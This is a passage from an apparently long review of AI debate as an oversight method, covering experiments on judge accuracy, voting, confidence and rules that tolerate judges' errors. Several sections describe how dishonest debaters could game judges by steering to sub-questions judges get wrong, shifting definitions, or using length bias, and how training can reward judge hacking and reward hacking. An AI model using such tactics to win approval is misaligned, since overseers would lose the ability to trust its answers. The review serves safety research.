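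Recognising the slanted side did not make people more accurate either. Those who recognised it were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for everyone else. This makes sense because half of the slanted speeches defended the truth, so a judge who distrusts every slanted speech will reject correct answers along with false ones. To benefit from noticing a slant, a judge has to ignore the presentation and weigh the argument itself, which is harder than becoming suspicious.

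Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. People who said they knew the particular bias well followed the slanted side as often as people who didn't.

### Two findings that may come from the stories

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. The gap was larger in the ordinary debates, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial effect of speaking order and say their balanced design rules out other explanations.

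The experiment can't separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the stories, because order varied between stories but not within them. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in the missing quarterback and the diamond necklace, and always second in the missing briefcase and the leprechaun's trophy. One pair of stories may simply have been easier. Among human judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair, but 29% and 51% on the second. The six model judges had the opposite pattern in the ordinary debates, with 5 of 12 verdicts correct on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second, but people and models may find different stories hard. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of difficulty.

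The study's most hopeful result has a similar problem. Two researchers sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But this pattern changes when the stories are analyzed separately, so the overall figures aren't enough to conclude that judges should look for physical evidence.

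| Story | Relied on physical evidence | Gave another main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | 12 of 19 right (63%) | 31 of 41 right (76%) |
| Diamond necklace | 29 of 34 right (85%) | 4 of 16 right (25%) |
| The two other stories | 2 of 3 right | 51 of 129 right (40%) |

Judges rarely cited physical evidence in the two hardest stories, so those stories mostly lower the accuracy of the group that gave other reasons. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The clear advantage for physical evidence comes from the necklace story, where heel marks were an important clue and an innocent colonel's large pockets distracted many of the other judges.

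Even there, cause and effect are uncertain. A judge already convinced by the true accuser would naturally cite that side's best clue when asked for a reason. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the association doesn't show that directing people toward physical evidence would make them more accurate. Relying on physical evidence also didn't visibly protect judges from slanted speeches. In slanted debates, judges who relied on it sided with the slanted debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave a reason.

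### When a debater can steer

The models in this experiment used slants because the researchers told them to. If a habit of presentation wins debates, training will reinforce it even if nobody tells the model to use it. Researchers call it judge hacking when an AI system wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors.

Predictable errors by a judge matter much more than random ones because a debater can exploit them. If a judge picks the wrong side at random 30% of the time, an honest debater beats a liar in 70% of debates, whatever tricks the liar tries, so training favours honesty. A judge who is right 95% of the time is far more accurate on average, but if that judge always misreads one kind of statistic, a liar who learns to use it can win every time.

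Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, rely on the same distinction between random and systematic errors in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their sketch concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company after being trained through debate. They expect a judge's random errors to average out over many rounds of training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. As with crowd ratings, collecting more answers reduces random errors but not the mistakes that judges share. Hilton and Irving also treat dealing with each kind of error as a separate requirement in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

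Steering makes systematic errors worse. Many versions of debate narrow a large claim step by step, as in the example of counting primes, so the judge decides one sub-question out of many that could have come up. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of sub-questions, and a claim could lead to any of 20. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge would get at least one of them wrong is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

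If a judge had an independent 5% chance of error on each of 20 sub-questions, a debate that ended on a random one would go wrong 5% of the time. But the chance of at least one error among the 20 is 64%, so a debater who knew where the judge's errors were, and could always lead the debate to one, could win up to 64% of the time. Raising the judge's accuracy to 99% would still leave an 18% chance of at least one error.

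These figures are a worst case. Some errors favour the honest side, and the honest debater also influences where the debate goes. But the liar decides how to break up the false claim. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a car ban would ruin a city's shops, and supports this with four statements about rents, parking, visitor numbers and average spending. If only the statement about average spending is false, and judges reliably misunderstand averages, the honest opponent has to dispute the very statement that judges are likely to get wrong. Real errors also tend to cluster rather than occur independently. This means the liar can exploit fewer claims, but can more easily learn where the openings are.

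A dishonest debater might win even if the judge makes no mistake on a sub-question. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. "Car-free" might mean a ban on private cars in a statement about injuries, and a ban on all vehicles, including delivery vans, in a statement about shops. Both statements could be true, but the conclusion that combines them would not follow. A judge who sees only the last sub-question cannot notice that the definition changed.

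All of this can happen without an AI system planning to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents take over alignment research, their work will contain systematic, undetected errors even if no agent is trying to sabotage it, because much of that research consists of tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) study this problem theoretically in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average. Carro and colleagues concede that their own experiment measures only average reliability, because their debaters defended statements assigned to them. The other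 experiments with human judges described so far have the same limitation, because the researchers chose the questions and answers, so no debater could look for the topics on which people are most easily misled.

### What a safety case would need from its judges

Average accuracy can be enough in a setting where a few mistakes do little harm, and Buhl and colleagues build their argument around such a setting. Their research system works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that developers reset regularly, and training continues while the system is in use. The main danger they consider is that the system concentrates its harmful answers in the cases that human judges can't catch, so that a few errors together form a plan.

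Buhl and colleagues would use trial debates to support the claim that judges are good enough. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, but a judge who does well there may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can verify. On those questions, researchers could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, as the detective experiment did. These checks would miss any bias that nobody has thought to test for. It is also unclear how small the judges' systematic error has to be. Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong safety case of this kind is possible yet, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts.

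They also leave out questions that involve value judgments, and choose AI research as a topic partly because they expect people to be less biased about it. A debate about abortion, gun control or banning cars would involve value judgments, and people would probably be more biased about it.

### Does an opponent cancel out persuasion?

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI outperformed debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If a debater can use that ability for either side, judges might reward persuasive skill instead of truth.

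The usual reply is that debaters in AI debate are equally skilled, so if both use the same persuasive techniques, the effects should cancel out and judges should decide on the evidence. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges did become more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, although most of that evidence comes from model judges. Raising a donation also differs from winning a debate, because a donation has no correct answer and a debater's argument has to withstand a reply.

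The detective experiment is weaker evidence against this reply than Liu and colleagues suggest. They write that presentation can influence people even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, but they rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the ordinary version of the argument, and never pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon into plain words. The experiment shows that a slant can work when nobody mentions it, but not whether it still works after an opponent points it out.

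No debate had a slant on both sides, although training two copies of one model against each other would probably produce that. The two slants might cancel out, or they might help liars more, because a debater with weak evidence has more use for a fallacy than one with strong evidence. Even slants of equal strength could distract the judge from the evidence, making verdicts depend more on chance. An experiment could test these possibilities by adding debates in which both sides use the slant, and others in which the opponent reads the slanted speech before replying.

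### Debaters trained against a model judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when debaters do learn from verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task well, and RLAIF is training in which an AI system provides the score. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

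Without a critic, the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was about 75% with the critic and 73% without it, while training on the known answers reached 77%. Accuracy with the critic also held up as training continued. This matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't have the answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

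This is the best support here for the idea that an opponent limits manipulation. In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some such way.

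No person judged any of these debates, so they don't show how well people would assess debaters trained this way. A human judge might resist the long criticisms that fooled the model but be misled by something else. The word limit also worked because the researchers could see that the critic was winning almost every debate, which was clearly wrong because the problems had known answers. On a contested question, a debater that kept winning might simply seem to have the better case.

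## What makes judges more accurate?

Developers can protect judges by restricting the debaters, as Kenton and colleagues did with a word limit. They can also try to improve the judging by asking more people, ignoring verdicts that judges are unsure about, giving judges help or training, or designing debates that still work when judges make mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these methods on people, but others are only proposals.

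### Asking more judges

The simplest remedy is a vote. If three judges each have a probability *p* of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking a majority vote of independent judges raises accuracy if the typical judge is right more than half the time and lowers it if the typical judge is right less often. In the main test by Carro and colleagues, 57.6% of judges chose the right answer after reading a debate about unfamiliar science. A majority of three judges with that accuracy would be right 61.3% of the time, and a majority of seven 66.2%. Before the debate, only 41.3% of the judges were right, and a majority of three judges with that accuracy would be right 37.1% of the time.

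Real judges don't make independent errors, because some questions mislead almost everyone. If 80% of judges get the easy half of the questions right but only 35% get the misleading half right, a single judge would be right 57.5% of the time. A majority vote of three judges would be right on 89.6% of the easy questions and 28.2% of the misleading ones, or 58.9% overall, a gain of only 1.4 points. A panel of several hundred would be right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every misleading one, so its accuracy would be about 50%, worse than a single judge's.

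In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. The majority verdict of five independent raters would have been right about 90% of the time, so voting produced a little over a third of the gain possible with independent raters. The same sentences probably fooled several raters at once, although the researchers also counted every tie as a verdict of "inaccurate", which may have lowered the majority's accuracy slightly.

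### Voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues applied voting to debates by grouping people who had already judged a debate alone. They sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then counted each group's votes. In a second count, they gave more weight to votes from more confident judges.

| Groups and method | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
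| All 72 groups, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| All 72 groups, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| 36 groups where most members held the true general belief, majority vote | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 36 groups where most members held the false general belief, majority vote | 19.4% | 41.7% |

Most of the 19-point rise comes from the debate rather than from voting. Among these 216 people, 19.9% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 6.9% did the reverse, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points. Voting widened the difference because it lowered the starting accuracy, which was below 50%, and raised the final accuracy, which was above 50%.

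After the debate, about 59% of single judges in the three experiments that supplied these people had the right answer, compared with 62.5% of three-person groups that voted. This gain of about 4 points is close to what the formula predicts for independent judges. But with only 72 groups, the 62.5% has a rough 95% interval from 51% to 74%, so voting may have added nothing. The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is weaker still, since weighting got 47 groups right instead of 45.

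The last row of the table is the most worrying for contested questions: when most members of a group began with the false belief, the group was still wrong more often than right after the debate. On a real question, developers would not know which belief is false, so they could not tell such a group from an accurate one.

### Letting judges talk

Group discussion did not improve judges' accuracy in a study by Carro and colleagues, even though discussion, unlike a vote, lets a judge who has noticed a flaw explain it to the others. The 127 participants read a debate, answered alone, and then discussed the question online in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, who ended the conversation after 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. About as many people gave up a right answer as gave up a wrong one, but average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1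 out of 100.

Another 105 people each talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence again rose by 5 points. Developers who want to weight verdicts by confidence should ask judges how confident they are before they talk to each other, because discussion seems to make people more confident without making them more accurate.

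The researchers had reason to expect a better result from discussion. They cite Navajas and colleagues (2018), who found that one minute of discussion in small groups improved collective accuracy. But the researchers' own judges had just read arguments for both sides, so a short conversation may have added little.

Diversity among judges might also matter. With language models as judges, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed different models with different assigned backgrounds. Discussion did not help panels of copies of one model, and forcing three copies to reach a consensus made them less accurate. The study did not make the same comparison with human panels, so it is unclear whether this applies to people.

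### Keeping only confident verdicts

Developers could also train only on verdicts that judges feel sure about. In data that Carro and colleagues pooled from their debate experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right. Accuracy was 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 gave an accuracy of 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, which implies that the verdicts below 85 were right about 56% of the time.

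Debate is meant for hard questions, and judges are probably least sure about those. If developers discard the verdicts that judges are unsure about, training on the rest would reward good arguments on easy questions and leave the debaters' behaviour on hard ones unsupervised. A debater with a weak case could also avoid the penalty for losing by confusing the judge enough that developers drop the verdict.

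Confidence doesn't always indicate accuracy. In the detective experiment, the most confident judges were usually wrong. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 while accuracy fell slightly. Developers would therefore need to check whether confidence predicts accuracy for each new kind of question and debater, which requires questions with known answers.

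Developers can give uncertain cases to a different judge instead of discarding them. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and sampled its verdict on each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, but only on 60.5% of the 280 it was least confident about. The majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3% of those 280. Using people for these sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

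The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences. The method also relies on the AI's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy. Developers might reasonably assume this of a fact-checker, but not of a system whose honesty they are trying to test.

### When help turns into deference

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people with an unreliable AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. This seems to show that people can catch an assistant's mistakes, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) offer a less encouraging explanation in *Confirmation Bias*.

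Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 conversations with an assistant about exam questions, taken from an earlier experiment. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them.

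A person who answers the questions they know and accepts an assistant's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking anything. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the assistant is right 75% of the time, and the person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. The person would score 70% alone. With the assistant's answers, the person scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%, but never catches a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. A supervisor like this would be useless once the AI system knew everything the supervisor knew.

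The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions would also cause longer conversations and more mistakes. When people discussed long stories, where they could not have known the answers beforehand, the length of the conversation was not significantly related to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, using questions too difficult for most people to answer alone. All the participants could chat with the model, and half also saw a one-turn debate in which it argued for each of the two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also saw the debate were right 73% of the time, not significantly less often than the model. Both groups would have done at least as well by always accepting the model's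 answers.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time in their main study. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first said how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six research questions per problem, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

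The guidance did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from −3 to 1 percentage points, which makes a large benefit from this particular guidance unlikely. GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so after weeks of work participants had again done no better than if they had accepted every answer it gave.

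Poor guidance was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One participant who trusted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

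A careful judge will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, because a search that finds nothing against an answer is some evidence that it is right. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the answer is wrong, a search has a 20% chance of revealing this, and if it is right, the search finds nothing against it. An empty search is then 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely if the answer is right, so the odds rise to 3.75 to 1 and the judge should be 79% sure.

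But a careful judge's average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In this example, one in five searches on wrong answers lowers the judge's confidence to zero and the other four raise it to 79%, for an average of 63%. In the study, average confidence in wrong answers rose. This supports the claim of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. However, 12 wrong answers are a small sample of the mistakes an AI system could make.

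Neither experiment tested a debate with several turns. But Recchia and colleagues say they know of no public test in which human judges using any oversight method did better than people given only a leading model's best answer. The debate experiments with human judges mostly used consultants who were wrong half the time.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help people can use without trusting the AI too much. On the 280 sentences that were hardest for their AI fact-checker, they compared unassisted raters with raters who saw different parts of its work: its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict, and confidence.

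Showing raters the search results and quotations, without the reasoning or verdict, was the only combination that significantly improved accuracy. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unassisted raters. The gap was larger when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%), and they still did about as well as unassisted raters when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

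Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, at about 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

One group saw something like a one-turn debate, with one full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These raters did not defer too much, but they were no more accurate than unassisted raters and significantly less accurate than those who saw only evidence. They may have ignored the cases, since they had twice as much text to read as any other group. The model had also never been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak version of debate. Even so, the result fits the experiments with hidden stories, where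 verified quotations seemed to help judges more than the arguments around them.

The two studies suggest that judges should see evidence before they learn which answer the AI prefers. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study saw GPT-4's answer first, and doing their own research then made them more confident in it. But the studies' tasks also differed in difficulty. A web search can often show whether a sentence is accurate, while 20 minutes may not be enough to understand a point of surgery. An experiment that changed only the order would test this better.

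Debate has an advantage here because it can present two answers without revealing which one the model would give by itself. But Recchia and colleagues point out that if judges can guess the model's answer, their trust in the model could still influence them before either debater begins. This is especially likely when the question is whether the model itself is safe.

### Rubrics, checklists and practice

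Teachers use rubrics to mark essays more consistently, so a list of criteria might also help debate judges. No published experiment seems to have given a rubric or checklist to some debate judges and not to others.

The closest evidence on rubrics and checklists is mixed. Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts agreed with each other more after rewriting their guidelines, but that does not show they became more accurate. Recchia and colleagues gave participants research questions written for each answer, as a kind of checklist, and these did not help. The researchers suspect that some participants followed the list mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer. The detective experiment does not justify a rubric with an instruction to look for physical evidence either, because the apparent benefit came mainly from one story.

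A fixed rubric could also make judge hacking easier. If judges always reward a debater who cites a source, states a limitation and answers each objection, training will produce debaters who do these things whether or not their answer is true. A proper test would therefore need both debaters trained against judges who use the rubric and debaters who have never encountered it.

The evidence for practice is slightly better. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters after several rounds of fact-checking, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, a bigger improvement than voting had produced. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to practise, so some of the gain could have come from weaker raters leaving.

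Help that had worked for beginners did not work for experienced raters. Seeing the evidence did not improve their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. Assistance that helps new judges in a test may therefore fail with the experienced judges an AI company would employ.

The judges in the most successful debate experiments had also practised, but neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues compared them with unpractised judges. A trial could randomly assign some people to judge 50 practice debates and learn the right answers, then test everyone on new subjects. New subjects matter because judges who practise on stories could learn to trust any genuine quotation, which could mislead them in a debate about scientific studies.

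It is also unclear whether judges should take more time. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks whether longer reflection would be worth getting fewer verdicts. It notes that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions, and asks whether judges of AI outputs can learn to divide their time sensibly.

### Rules that tolerate a judge's mistakes

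Some proposals change the rules of debate so that a judge's mistakes do less damage. Barnes and Christiano, who found in 2020 that debaters could win by using ambiguous language, proposed cross-examination. A debater might, for example, change the meaning of "car-free" partway through a debate. Under cross-examination, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know where the argument went next, so it can't adjust its definition to fit. UK AISI's agenda notes that more recent experiments with human debaters, such as Michael and colleagues', did not use this rule, and that human debaters cannot fully reproduce it because nobody can save a copy of a person's mind. It also lists prover-estimator debate, a newer design meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, as untested.

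Hilton and Irving go further in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a theoretical proposal for debates in which judges have blind spots that nobody has identified. They assume that a judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, which they call ε. The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones on which he rejects the judge's answer. The rule can mark at most a share ε of all questions.
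3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if she can make her case despite these replacements.

If judges are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, an ideal Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. Alice then can't win with a false claim by leading the debate to a question that judges get wrong.

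The drawback is that Alice may lose when she is right. Say there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. Alice claims, correctly, that a car ban would not hurt a city's shops. If her case depends on how the judge interprets one average, Bob marks that question and wins. But if she has 20 separate lines of evidence, each sufficient by itself and leading to a different question, Bob can block only ten, and she wins with one of the others.

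Perhaps few claims have that much support. A commenter on the proposal objects that the questions relevant to one claim can be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If the example had a million possible questions, Bob could mark 10,000, probably enough to cover everything anyone could ask about one city's shops. Alice would then lose however good her evidence was. The objection assumes that Bob chooses his rule after hearing the claim.

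A rule that covers every possible question is also far too large to write down, so Hilton and Irving adapt the saved copies from cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question comes up, it asks Cliff whether to reject the judge's answer, then resets him so that he can't adapt to earlier questions. It also asks Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the proposal has no settled solution to this.

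### Where the mistakes are

The guarantee depends on which questions researchers use to measure the judge's errors. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions that people normally face from those that come up once debaters have learned to debate well. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions. But if trained debaters steered half of their debates into that 1%, the judge would be wrong in half of their debates.

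*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a recent paper on automated research, gives a reason to expect this kind of steering. It argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that AI systems will make errors unlike human ones, so reviewers' experience with human mistakes may be a poor guide.

Developers can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, so they could estimate ε by sampling those questions and comparing ordinary judges' answers with the correct ones. Where no answer key exists, a reply posted under the proposal suggests using answers from teams with more expertise and time as a partial substitute. It also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it slightly. This would show how much judge error the system can allow for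 while still making progress, but not how much error judges make.

Showing that ε is small would take many questions, even with a perfect answer key. If judges made no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen questions, researchers could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. In the experiments described so far, judges' error rates after debates ranged from 12% with verified quotations to almost half in the detective stories. Those judges decided whole debates, whereas judges under the proposal would answer narrower questions, which might be easier. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurements as training continued, because the debaters could learn to bring up different questions.

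A single error rate also doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling debate judges with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes. For example, one judge might accept 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones, while another accepts 50% of true claims and 16% of false ones. Both are right 67% of the time if half the claims are true, and under the theory they are equally good at telling true claims from false ones. But the first judge accepts about three times as many false claims, so developers worried about deception should prefer the second, or ask the first to be stricter.

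Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that the training process model what an evaluator believed the AI was doing, rather than try to avoid the evaluator's mistakes. If someone praised a program because they wrongly thought it had passed its tests, the system would ideally learn that the person values working programs, not programs that only appear to pass. Their analysis is mainly theoretical, and they describe their idea for extracting such beliefs from an AI model's internal workings as preliminary.

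Each of these methods would be harder to apply to a dispute about values. A team of specialists given a month could find out whether a judge had misread a traffic study. If the team and the judge still disagreed about whether fewer injuries justify a car ban, researchers would have no reason to treat the judge's answer as the wrong one.
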